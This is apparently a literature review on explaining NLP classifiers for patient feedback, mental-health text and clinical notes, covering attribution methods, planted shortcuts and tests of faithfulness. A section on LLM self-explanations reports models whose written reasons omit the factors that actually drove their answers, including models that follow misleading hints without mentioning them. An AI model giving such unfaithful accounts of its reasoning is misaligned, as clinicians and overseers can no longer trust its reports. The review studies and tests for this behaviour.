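Most research on patient feedback has used older tools such as VADER. *The Use of Natural Language Processing to Interpret Unstructured Patient Feedback* (Feizollah, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 studies found in searches from February 2024. Sentiment analysis was the most common technique, used in 32 studies. Of these, 11 used VADER, 8 used basic machine learning such as naive Bayes or decision trees, and only 3 used neural networks. Several others used commercial services, such as those from IBM and Baidu. The reviewers found little evidence that health services use these methods in practice.

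Researchers still use word lists. Aggarwal, Joseph and Jaganathan (2025), in *Sentiment Analysis in Healthcare*, compared VADER with BERT and Flair, another open-source tool, on reviews of pain-management physicians. These reviews are hard to score with a word list because "pain" is part of the specialty's name.

Researchers often count words to try to explain the sentiment they find. In one study that Feizollah and colleagues describe, positive reviews of psychiatrists mentioned "time" and "caring", while negative ones mentioned "medication". Such counts describe the reviews but don't show which words the classifier used.

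The counts can also be circular. The review identifies pain management as a major influence on patients' satisfaction with hand, scoliosis and spine surgery, and all three studies it cites for this used VADER. If a tool lowers the score of a patient's review for containing the word "pain", some link between pain and low sentiment is bound to appear. Patients' own star ratings are a better guide, and Feizollah and colleagues cite several studies in which sentiment scores followed these ratings closely. But a tool's scores can match the ratings on average and still be wrong for most reviews that mention pain.

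### Attributions for drug reviews

Žunić and colleagues computed attributions for a transformer, BERT. They used 1,232 one-sentence reviews from Drugs.com, each mentioning a sign or symptom. They gave BERT each sentence followed by the symptom, such as "pain", and trained it to classify the sentiment towards that symptom as positive or negative. The best version of BERT they explained was right on 94% of 247 test reviews, compared with 82% for their earlier network.

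The labels make this result harder to interpret. They come from the star rating of the whole review, and Žunić and colleagues chose one-sentence reviews so that the rating would probably apply to the symptom. A model could therefore score well by classifying the general tone without using the symptom. A better test would use sentences like "It cured my headache but gave me terrible nausea" and change only the target symptom. Both the label and the attribution should then change.

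The researchers used integrated gradients to explain the model. In one favourable review about pain, the highest scores went to words one or two grammatical steps from "pain", while "help", which was further away, scored low. They then tested whether words closer to the symptom generally score higher. The correlation between score and distance was −0.074 when distance was measured in grammatical steps and −0.069 when it was measured in words. They concluded that BERT uses grammar when classifying sentiment.

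Both correlations are statistically significant but tiny. A correlation of −0.074 means distance accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in the scores, and the two correlations are too close to show that grammar matters more than word order. The averages are slightly better evidence that grammar matters more, since scores fell sharply beyond three grammatical steps but were nearly level from one to six words away. But Žunić and colleagues didn't delete the high-scoring words to see whether the prediction changed, and no clinician or patient judged the highlights.

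Attributions could have helped explain another of their results. When they used a version of BERT that ignores capital letters, accuracy dropped from 94% to 78%. That version classified "Excellent headache reliever!" and "Love this medicine, no headache" as negative. It misclassified 47 sentences that the other version got right, most of which began with an emotional word such as "excellent", "good" or "sadly". A smaller model showed a similar gap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

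Žunić and colleagues suspect that the first word strongly influences the prediction because it sits next to the classification token, which BERT uses to classify the text. This can't be the full reason, since the word comes first in both versions. Comparing the first word's score in the two models would show whether one relies on it more, and moving the word to the end of the sentence would test the effect directly. If the more accurate model depends on opening words, it could misclassify a sarcastic review that starts with "Great".

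### Explaining the wrong thing

An attribution explains the label a model learned to predict, which in some studies isn't the patient's opinion. Chaudhary, Pokhrel and colleagues (2025), in *Drug Review Sentiment Analysis*, report that BERT classified drug reviews as positive, neutral or negative with 0.96 accuracy. Their dataset included patients' star ratings, but they trained BERT on labels from a RoBERTa model instead. The 0.96 therefore measures how often BERT's labels match RoBERTa's. If the word "cancer" made RoBERTa more likely to label a review negative, BERT would learn the same pattern, and its accuracy would go up. The study did not compute attributions for BERT, but they would show which words it uses to predict RoBERTa's labels.

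Some claims for such models also go beyond what any explanation could support. *Predicting patients' sentiments about medications using artificial intelligence techniques* suggests that its classifier could help clinicians prescribe, because its decisions are transparent. But even a perfect explanation would show only why the model classified a review as favourable, not whether the drug had worked for the reviewer, let alone whether it would work for the next patient.

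Finding reports of side effects is a more promising use, because a phrase like "gave me a rash" is evidence that a pharmacist can check. In *Towards Trustworthy Healthcare AI*, Sunny applied five explanation methods to this task, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. The work is a student project, so its results need confirmation.

Public-health researchers have also begun to explain classifiers of social-media opinion. *Explainable AI for sentiment analysis of human metapneumovirus (HMPV) using XLNet* used SHAP's Partition Explainer to explain a transformer that classifies sentiment about a respiratory virus. Readers of such an explanation should first check whether the score comes from the writer's opinion or from the name of the disease.

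People can write about vaccines in a negative tone and still favor vaccination. Someone who writes "Furious that the clinic has run out of flu vaccine" is angry but clearly wants the vaccine. An attribution for negative sentiment should highlight "furious", whereas a model of vaccine hesitancy should give that word little weight. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis and Hesitancy Analysis* tested language models on both tasks and left explanation to future work, suggesting attention heat maps as one possibility. Deleting words and measuring how the output changes would be a better starting point, because attention weights can be only loosely related to a model's output.

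### Depression and other conditions on Reddit

Classifiers of mental-health text have a further problem because a post rarely shows whether its author is ill. Researchers often rely on what users write about themselves. One large dataset labels Reddit users by condition if they wrote something like "I was officially diagnosed with depression last month", and covers 20,406 such users and 335,952 controls. *Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior* (Kerz, Zanwar and colleagues, 2023) used this dataset for models of depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and a second dataset for stress.

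The dataset's creators removed all posts in mental-health forums and all posts with terms such as "diagnosis" or "suffering from", for both diagnosed users and controls. They did this to try to prevent a model from learning only the vocabulary of a depression forum.

The filter was a sensible precaution, but the remaining posts still differ in more than symptoms. Each label applies to all of a user's posts, so a depressed user's post about football still counts as an example of depression. If the diagnosed users are younger than the controls or have different hobbies, a model can learn those differences instead of symptoms. Diagnosed users also wrote less, averaging 161 posts each compared with 310 for controls. And because the filter removed many of the plainest descriptions of illness, a model trained on the remaining posts may do badly on messages to a clinic, where patients describe their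 illness openly.

Kerz and colleagues used LIME and AGRAD, an attention-based method, to find which categories of words their transformers relied on. They also trained recurrent networks on features that people can understand, such as sentence complexity, readability and emotional vocabulary. They then removed one group of features at a time to see which mattered for each condition. This tests the model more directly than a list of highlighted words does. The result still needs interpreting, because a difference in readability could reflect a symptom or the users' education.

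An explanation for a depression classifier might highlight "can't sleep", "my meds" and "this sub" ("sub" is Reddit users' term for a forum). "Can't sleep" may describe a symptom. "My meds" suggests that the writer is already in treatment, so it's of little use for finding people no doctor has seen. "This sub" reflects where the researchers collected the posts. Clinicians could sort a model's top phrases this way, which would show what the phrases mean but not how much the model depends on them.

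To measure that, a developer could delete all the treatment words from a set of test posts and see how far accuracy falls, then do the same with the forum words. If accuracy hardly changes, the model probably relies on something else, though not necessarily symptoms. Testing it on text from a different source, such as messages to a clinic from patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed, would help settle the question.

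### A ClinicalBERT study with no patient text

*Contextual Semantic Pattern Recognition for Mental Health Monitoring Using ClinicalBERT Transformers* (Sun, November 2026) reported an accuracy of 90.2% for a model that predicts whether a psychiatric patient improved, stayed the same or deteriorated. Sun explained the model with SHAP and LIME and wrote that the explanations let clinicians understand its reasoning, but there are several reasons to doubt that claim.

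The data are 500 synthetic records from Kaggle, with columns such as age, diagnosis, medication and sleep quality. Software turned each record into a standard passage of text, so the model never processed anything written by a patient or doctor. If the explanations show that poor sleep counts towards a prediction of deterioration, this reflects how the records were generated rather than how patients fare.

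The text may also reveal the label that the model has to predict. Sun's example describes a 32-year-old woman with anxiety and ends "with partial clinical improvement", which is close to the label. The published procedure also lists outcome-related attributes among those included in the text. If the real inputs look like the example, the model could get many cases right from the last few words alone. An accuracy of 90%, rather than nearly 100%, suggests that any such leak is incomplete. SHAP and LIME are well suited to finding it, since "improvement" should rank near the top if the model relies on it. Deleting the phrase and rerunning the model would confirm the leak.

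The reported accuracies are also hard to reconcile with the size of the test set. Sun held back 20% of the records for testing, or about 100, so each record changes the accuracy by about one percentage point. Yet two of the comparison models differ by only 0.2 points (78.4% and 78.6%), which would require more than 300 test records. Sun gives a 95% confidence interval of 89.3% to 91.1% for the main result, but with 100 test records it would be roughly 83% to 95%.

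Sun acknowledges that the study didn't test whether the explanations were faithful or stable, whether SHAP and LIME agreed, or whether clinicians found the explanations sensible. Because of these missing tests and the doubts about the data, the study is not good evidence that explanations help in mental-health care.

### Test sentences for a sentiment or distress classifier

A developer can look for many of these faults with short, unambiguous sentences. Each sentence below comes with a change that should either alter the model's output predictably or leave it unchanged.

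| What it tests | Sentence | Correct label | What a sound attribution should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic word | The cancer clinic rang on Tuesday. | Neutral | "Cancer" scores near zero, and replacing it with "eye" changes nothing |
| Negation as praise | I had no side effects. | Positive | "No side effects" counts towards positive as a phrase, and deleting "no" makes the label negative |
| Negation as complaint | It had no effect on my pain. | Negative | "No effect" carries the score, and replacing it with "a great effect" makes the label positive |
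| Sarcasm | Great, another three-hour wait. | Negative | "Another three-hour wait" counts strongly towards negative, "Great" doesn't cancel it out, and replacing the complaint with "no wait at all" makes the label positive |
| Mixed opinion | The nurse was lovely, but I waited three hours. | Mixed | Both halves count towards "mixed", and deleting either one leaves a plainly positive or negative comment |
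| Understated distress | I'm fine, I just don't see much point in getting up. | Distress | "Don't see much point in getting up" carries the score, "fine" doesn't outweigh it, and deleting everything after "fine" removes the distress label |
| Another person's distress | My brother is depressed. | No sign of distress in the writer | "My brother" offsets "depressed", and changing the opening to "I am" raises the score sharply |
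| Treatment word | My psychiatrist has moved to a new office. | No distress | "Psychiatrist" scores near zero, and replacing it with "dentist" changes nothing |

The developer should look at the label first. If the model calls the sarcastic comment positive, a faithful attribution will highlight "Great", which shows the developer which word misled the model. If the label is right but the highlights look wrong, the suggested change shows whether the explanation or the model is at fault. For example, the model may label the cancer clinic's call neutral while the heat map shows a large negative score for "cancer". If replacing that word with "eye" makes no difference, the heat map is probably wrong.

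Negated phrases in patient reviews need a score of their own, as "denies chest pain" does in clinical notes. Sarcasm is harder to judge from single words. A model that recognises sarcasm could treat "great" as part of a sarcastic pattern, so the word may even count towards the negative label.

One sentence of each kind proves very little, so the developer needs several dozen with different wording. Clinicians and former patients should write the examples of understated distress, because developers may not know how people in difficulty describe it. Errors on these examples also matter most, since a model that interprets "I'm fine" literally could leave someone without help.

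### What people say they want from explanations

Patients also use reviews to choose a doctor, and software that summarises them could explain why it counted a review as positive or negative. In *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, Alamoudi and Solaiman (2026) asked 60 people what they would want from such a system. About 82% agreed that it would save them time, and 82% chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale when asked whether explanations would increase their trust.

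The participants gave opinions on a proposal without using a working system or seeing its explanations, and 85% had never used anything similar. They were also unusually well prepared, since 95% had a degree and 70% described their knowledge of AI as intermediate or advanced. Alamoudi and Solaiman acknowledge that the results may not apply to patients who are less familiar with digital tools.

The answers also depended on how the question was asked. When asked directly, most people rated explanations as very important. In open-ended questions about what would attract them to the system, only 8 of the 60 mentioned explanations or transparency, while 18 mentioned ease of use. When asked what would put them off, 18 mentioned inaccurate results and 17 complexity, but only 4 mentioned a lack of clear explanations. People seem to want explanations when offered them, but they care more that the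 system is accurate and simple.

Several participants wanted to know whether reviews were genuine, and some wanted to be able to go back to the original text. Attribution methods don't provide either. If a fake review praised a surgeon, a faithful attribution would highlight the positive words just as it would in a real review.

Alamoudi and Solaiman plan to compare a short written explanation with one that also highlights parts of the review. They intend to measure understanding, trust, effort and willingness to rely on the system. Participants could become more willing to rely on it even when the summaries are wrong, so the comparison should include some reviews that the model has misclassified. Asking participants which explanation they prefer is a poor substitute for such a test. In Zafar and colleagues' experiment, highlighting the top words did not help crowdworkers label film reviews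 more accurately.

Only 20% of the participants preferred highlighted keywords alone, the form most attribution methods produce, while 27% wanted text only and 45% wanted text combined with visuals or keywords. A person or another model would have to write that text, which can claim more than the scores support. If "nurse" and "unhappy" both score highly, the obvious summary is that the patient was unhappy with the nurse, even if the review reads "I was unhappy about the wait, but the nurse was lovely."

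## Explanations that language models write themselves

A hospital can classify notes without training a classifier by giving a general-purpose language model each note with an instruction such as "Answer HIGH or LOW risk" and using the answer as the label. The model can also write reasons for its answer, and many users will read only that explanation. Attribution methods still work on these models, but the analyst first has to decide which of the model's numerical outputs to explain.

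### Scoring the words in a prompt

A generative model computes a probability for every token that could come next, not for each label. Suppose it gives "HIGH" 0.30, "LOW" 0.10 and all other openings, such as "Based", 0.60. Deleting a phrase from the note changes these to 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. The probability of "HIGH" has halved, but "HIGH" is still three times as likely as "LOW", so the phrase affected how the answer starts and not which label wins. Analysts therefore explain the difference between two log-probabilities,

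$$F(x)=\log p(\text{HIGH}\mid x)-\log p(\text{LOW}\mid x),$$

which is 1.10 in both cases.

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference and pools variants of a label, such as "High" and "HIGH". When there are more than two labels, the analyst can subtract the log-probability of the most likely other label. For answers of several tokens, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probability of each token given the ones before it. That total also depends on the answer's wording, so a word in the note could get a high score just because it makes "pneumonia" more likely than "lung infection".

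Because the instructions are part of the input, changing them can change the scores for the patient's data. Liu and colleagues turned 768 patient records into short texts and asked four open models to classify diabetes risk. Adding a sentence saying that a missed case and a false alarm were equally serious shifted the scores of several tokens, including "148" and "diabetes", from HIGH towards LOW. In the largest model, the sentence cut the odds of HIGH by about two thirds for the median patient.

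The researchers also varied the stated costs. A higher cost for missed cases should push a model towards HIGH, and a higher cost for false alarms should push it towards LOW. Only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording shifted as expected in both cases, and neither did so after the researchers rephrased the sentence. An attribution therefore holds only for one exact prompt, which the analyst should record along with the model version.

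Closed services may not return probabilities. The analyst then has to send the same prompt many times, count the answers, and repeat this with part of the note changed. With 50 runs of each version, chance alone can produce a difference of about 20 percentage points, so detecting small effects takes many more runs. Free-text answers are even harder to analyze, and *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text.

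### Attributions on clinical cases

Foppen et al. used the attribution library Captum to apply integrated gradients to Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. On 20 breast-cancer cases, the highest-scoring tokens matched the clinical factors the researchers expected. They conclude that small models can provide the traceability that regulators require.

The study shows that a hospital could compute such scores on cheap hardware without sending patient data elsewhere. It is weak evidence that the scores are right, because agreement with clinical expectations tests whether they are plausible, not whether they are faithful. Foppen et al. call the work a proof of concept and describe the scores as statistical associations.

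Liu and colleagues computed attributions by multiplying gradients by the model's internal activations at several layers, and the results differed by layer. In the first layer, the scores were scattered over tokens such as "glucose", "pregnancies" and the unit "Hg". The pattern had changed by layer 29, and the last layer showed almost nothing, probably because only the final position determines the model's answer by then.

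The most informative of these studies scored whole facts instead of tokens. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, hid facts from five open models and measured how far each diagnosis led its best rival. They also calculated interactions, the part of an effect that appears only when facts occur together. For two facts $a$ and $b$,

$$I(a,b)=v(a,b)-v(a)-v(b)+v(\varnothing).$$

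In the triage note "denies chest pain", the interaction is 0.12 − 0.08 − 0.80 + 0.10 = −0.66. It captures the negation, which a separate score for each part could not.

Five medical reviewers judged 130 strong interactions from one dataset and found 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 were among those the software had flagged for misusing absent findings. In some, "no recent travel" counted towards a diagnosis of an asthma attack or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Scores for single facts would have revealed none of the 11, and scores for pairs of facts would have revealed only 4. The reviewers saw a selected sample, so 11 in 130 is not an error rate. An odd interaction may also matter little to the final diagnosis, so Liao and colleagues removed suspicious facts and ran the models again. Removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, sharply reduced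 two models' preference for that diagnosis, but only one changed its answer.

### How to test a written explanation

An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it. Reasoning written before the answer, known as chain of thought, can influence it but may still leave out factors that mattered. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that faithfulness depends on the type of explanation, the model and the task. Explanations that are faithful for film reviews may therefore not be faithful for hospital notes.

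The usual test of such an explanation is to change one fact in the case, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that fact. In an invented example, a note describes a 58-year-old woman with chest tightness, jaw pain and sweating. A model must answer CARDIAC or ANXIETY and give its reasons, and the analyst runs each version of the note 50 times. The model answers CARDIAC in 30 of the runs on the original note.

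| Fact | Change | CARDIAC answers out of 50 | Effect | Explanations that cite the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | "woman" becomes "man" | 45 | 0.226 | 2% |
| Jaw pain | removed | 20 | 0.081 | 90% |
| Sweating | removed | 29 | 0.001 | 96% |

The effect is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers $P'$ is from the original $P$:

$$\sum_y P'(y)\log\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}.$$

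For sex, this is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226. The patient's sex affects the answer most, but the explanations almost never mention it. They nearly always cite sweating, which hardly affects the answer. The correlation between the last two columns is −0.95, whereas faithful explanations would have a correlation close to 1.

The test shows that the explanations leave out the patient's sex. The model may still be right to use it, because sex and age can be sound clinical evidence. For example, changing a patient's age from 58 to 28 ought to make a heart problem less likely. Like occlusion, the test can also miss a fact that the model uses if other facts in the note point to the same answer.

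### Results on medical questions

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed this correlation test and applied it to 30 medical licensing exam questions from the MedQA dataset. They had GPT-4o remove one fact at a time from each question and collected 50 answers to every version. Because 50 answers give a noisy estimate, they used a statistical model that pools information from similar facts.

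| Model | Faithfulness | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but all three scores are well below 1. One question described a 19-year-old with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect for Claude (0.32). Claude's explanations never mentioned it, but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

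*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer, each with an exact quotation from the question. When the researchers hid one quotation at a time and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

The researchers take this as a sign that the models justify their answers after the fact. But exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could use all of them and still reach the same answer when one is hidden. The researchers accept that hiding one step at a time gives only a lower bound. They also report that hiding quotations corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. For ChatGPT-5, however, the correction rate is based on the 8 questions it had originally got wrong.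 Hiding the quotations also lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points across the three models.

Their test with misleading hints is more convincing because the cause of the changed answers is clear. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" that pointed to a wrong option. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while those of the other two almost never did. Clinical notes can contain similar hints, such as a referring doctor's suspected diagnosis. A model might repeat that diagnosis and support it with symptoms from the note.

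Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the percentages may no longer apply. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) still describes faithfulness as the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. It says the study by Afolabi and colleagues comes closest to a solution, but recommends the same kind of test for free-text diagnoses.

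### Sex and race

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added openings such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 MedQA questions and tested six models on them. The answers with and without an opening differed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). This figure probably overstates the effect of sex and race, because the openings also gave the patient's age as 45 unless the question already stated an age, even when the patient was a newborn. A fair comparison also needs to account for how often answers change when the same question is asked twice.

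When *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) changed only the patient's pronouns, the diagnoses stayed consistent but the written reasoning diverged in some cases.

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) removed words such as "she" from summaries of hospital stays, then altered the internal activations of an open model, OLMo-7B, to signal "male" or "female". They asked the model whether patients with anxiety were at risk of depression. In one pair of outputs, the "male" version reported no direct indication of risk, while the "female" version reported a possible risk and cited anxiety, alcohol withdrawal and an eviction. A doctor could find the eviction in the record and accept the explanation without any sign that the patient's sex had affected the answer. A few sample outputs can't show how often this happens, but they show why checking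 the cited facts is not enough to detect it.

### What would have changed the answer

Patients often want to know what would have changed their result. A language model can answer, for example, "If your blood pressure had been 110, I would have predicted low risk." Anyone with access to the model can test this by changing the number and running it again.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether several models could suggest changes to a text that would alter their own predictions. When the researchers asked for any such change, the best models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually much larger than necessary. When they asked for the smallest change, the models generally suggested one too small to alter the prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a more encouraging trend on general tasks, where the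 share of suggested changes that worked rose 12 points with each doubling of model size.

Purkayastha and colleagues found that medical questions were harder for the six models they tested. They asked each model to make a small, realistic change to a question so that a particular other option became correct, and only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. In one success, a model changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the correct dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. The best model, MedGemma 27B, succeeded 63.3% of the time. The low average is partly due to the design, because the target was the first other option on the list, and a small change can't always make that option correct. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, judged the plausibility of most of the changes, including some of its own, and no clinician checked its judgments.

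### Uses for each kind of explanation

Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025) argue in *LLMs for Explainable AI* that language models can turn complex outputs into narratives that people easily understand. This is an advantage over a heat map, which scores words but leaves the reader to work out how they are connected. A sentence such as "the patient denies chest pain, so a heart problem is less likely" states the connection in clinical terms.

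Written reasoning does sometimes affect the answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) edited a clinical detail in the reasoning of two medical models that process both images and text. The edit changed 32.5% of previously correct answers in one model and 46.0% in the other. For one of the models, however, the measured effect varied by about 40 points depending on how the researchers inserted the edit.

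Readability is a drawback when an explanation is unfaithful, because readers can't tell from fluent text that anything is wrong. Afolabi and colleagues had five doctors and ten lay people rate the three models' replies to 30 patient questions. The doctors rated some models clearly higher than others, but the lay people rated all three about equally well. This only hints that patients can't tell good replies from poor ones, because the groups were small and scored different qualities.

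The most useful written explanation for a clinician or billing coder quotes the record exactly. Software can confirm that each quotation exists, and the reader can judge whether it supports the label. The quotations can come from a different model than the one that chose the label. In *SHIELD*, a system for orthopaedic referrals, Llama 3.1 received each radiology report with another classifier's decision and picked out phrases to justify that decision. Its developers say that this supports clinical review but does not explain the classifier. The same limit applies to GPT-4o's scores for another model and to Gemini's evidence for ICD codes.

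A developer looking for shortcuts should use attributions of the log-probability difference, then delete the highest-scoring facts and run the model again. An auditor whose vendor returns only text can still change the patient's sex, age or suspected diagnosis in several hundred notes and count how often the label changes. The test should include details that ought to make no difference, because *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) found that clinically insignificant details significantly destabilised the hospitalisation risk scores of all four models it tested. A hospital should tell patients what would have changed the model's answer only after running the changed case through the model and confirming that the answer changes.

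## Do explanations help people catch errors?

There is stronger evidence that explanations help developers catch errors than that they help clinicians or billing coders. Developers use explanations to look for faults that affect many notes, such as a classifier's reliance on a ward name, whereas a clinician or coder has to notice that a particular label is wrong, often within a few minutes.

### How developers find a shortcut

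The search usually starts with a pooled list of top phrases from several hundred notes. The developer looks for any that a doctor wouldn't accept as a reason for the label. Four kinds of phrase are common suspects in clinical notes:

| Kind of phrase | Example in a pneumonia classifier | Edit that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Template text | A heading that only one department uses | Delete the heading, or add it to other notes |
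| Names of hospitals, wards and staff | "Ward 7B" | Swap in another ward |
| Demographic terms | "82-year-old" | Change the age slightly |
| Treatments that follow the diagnosis | "Started azithromycin" | Delete the treatment and keep the symptoms |

*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) used attributions to choose which words to edit, and found that models relied too heavily on named entities and topical keywords. Template text may be easier to deal with, because software can remove it. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) describes a tool that strips templated and copied passages from notes, with little effect on predictions of clinical outcomes. The study left open whether models trained on the shorter notes rely less on shortcuts.

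Treatments are harder to judge because their value as evidence depends on what the classifier is for. An antibiotic is reasonable evidence for a billing code assigned after discharge, but in a system meant to flag pneumonia before a doctor has diagnosed it, the antibiotic reveals the label. Choosing the inputs by hand doesn't remove this risk. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of acute respiratory distress syndrome, found that curated clinical variables also acted as shortcuts when they were proxies for the label.

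To confirm that a classifier relies on a suspicious phrase, a developer has to edit the text. In one dataset of sentence pairs described in *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), the word "never" is much more common in pairs labelled as contradictions (an odds ratio of 2.86), but this doesn't prove that a model trained on the data uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava test such cues in two steps. First, they compare how often the model wrongly predicts the label when the cue is present and when it is absent. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30 of 100 patients without pneumonia on ward 7B, but only 5 of 100 on other wards. The gap could have another cause, such as sicker patients on 7B. So in the second step, they use a language model to remove the cue while keeping the meaning of the text, and measure how far the predicted probability of the label falls.

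BERT relied on nine of the ten cues tested this way, while RoBERTa, trained on the same sentence pairs, relied on six. A hospital that replaces its classifier should therefore repeat the test, even if the training data stays the same.

Studying only the model's errors can also hide a shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an image classifier trained on pictures in which an artificial patch predicted the label. When the classifier mislabeled a picture without the patch, the heat map could not show the patch. Similarly, if the pneumonia classifier missed a patient on another ward, the attribution would score the words in that note, but the probability would be low because "Ward 7B" was missing. The developer also needs to explain confident, correct predictions, where the shortcut is visible.

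### How often attributions miss a planted shortcut

Researchers can measure how often attribution methods miss a shortcut by planting one. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added made-up tokens to film reviews and online comments so that the tokens determined the label. They trained models on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. On a test set in which every text contained the shortcut, these models were right almost 100% of the time, while models trained only on ordinary texts were right 50% of the time. The models trained on the mixture were therefore using the planted tokens.

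An attribution method should rank those tokens first. The figures below give the share of planted tokens that reached the top one or two places in BERT's explanations, with the range across three datasets:

| Method | A single token | A token that counts only if another is present | Two tokens whose order matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
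| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

Integrated gradients failed to rank the single decisive token first in up to 31% of texts, and input-times-gradient failed in up to 71%. Precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46 when the researchers averaged the gradient's components instead of taking their norm. They also report that another team, using averaged scores, had found planted tokens in only 12% to 13% of film reviews.

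The ranking of methods doesn't carry over to other models. In a recurrent network, input-times-gradient found the single token every time, while the gradient's norm missed it in most of the online comments. The results also differ from Zhou and Shah's deletion tests, where the size of the gradient beat only random ranking. A developer should therefore use planted cues to choose a method as well as to check one. The norm has no sign, so a developer who chooses it must also edit the text to see whether the word raises or lowers the output.

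These misses are less serious for developers, who can pool explanations across many notes, than for a coder who sees only one. A ward name that tops the list in only 40% of notes will still stand out across several hundred, because few other words recur so often.

Real shortcuts are probably harder to find than planted ones that always determine the label. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted words in Yelp reviews and found that these words had large SHAP scores, which shrank as the words predicted the label less reliably. The smaller scores may be faithful, since the model relied on the words less, but they are also easier to overlook.

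### Pneumonia and asthma

A developer can see a shortcut in an explanation and not recognise it as one. The best-known case dates from the mid-1990s and involved tables of patient data, not text. Researchers were predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

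A less accurate system with readable rules learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Sending them home because the model predicted a low risk would have deprived them of that care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it but decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them change the asthma weight by hand.

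Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model, which gives each variable its own curve and adds a few curves for pairs of variables:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

On 14,199 patients described by 46 variables, the model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The curve for asthma again showed a lower risk, as did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete or redraw any curve that looks dangerous.

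Testing the model on held-out patients could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Removing "asthma" from a record would raise the predicted risk, which would prove that the model uses the word but not that using it is dangerous. Someone had to know how hospitals treat asthma to recognize the danger. Clinicians should therefore read the pooled list together with the developer.

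### Suppressing unwanted concepts

Once developers have found a shortcut, they can delete it from the training texts or stop the model from using it. Mu and Chen (2026) take the second approach in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal state into thousands of narrower features. Their models use an intensive-care patient's discharge note to predict whether the patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The dataset has 49,832 MIMIC-IV notes, with about 1,830 deaths.

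They chose the unwanted features by showing a language model the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly. The model described each feature, put it in one of seven categories and classified it as related or unrelated to mortality. They ran this three times and suppressed a feature only if every run classified it as an artefact of formatting or de-identification and as unrelated to mortality. About half of the features classified as artefacts in at least one run met this standard. The suppressed features included line breaks, list markers and the placeholders that replace patients' names, similar to the underscores that Miok and colleagues found near the top of their LIME lists.

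Suppression means subtracting those features from the network's numbers at one layer. If $h_t$ is the list of numbers for token $t$, $z_{t,j}$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $w_j$ is the direction that represents it,

$$\tilde h_t=h_t-\sum_{j\in\text{artefacts}} z_{t,j}\,w_j.$$

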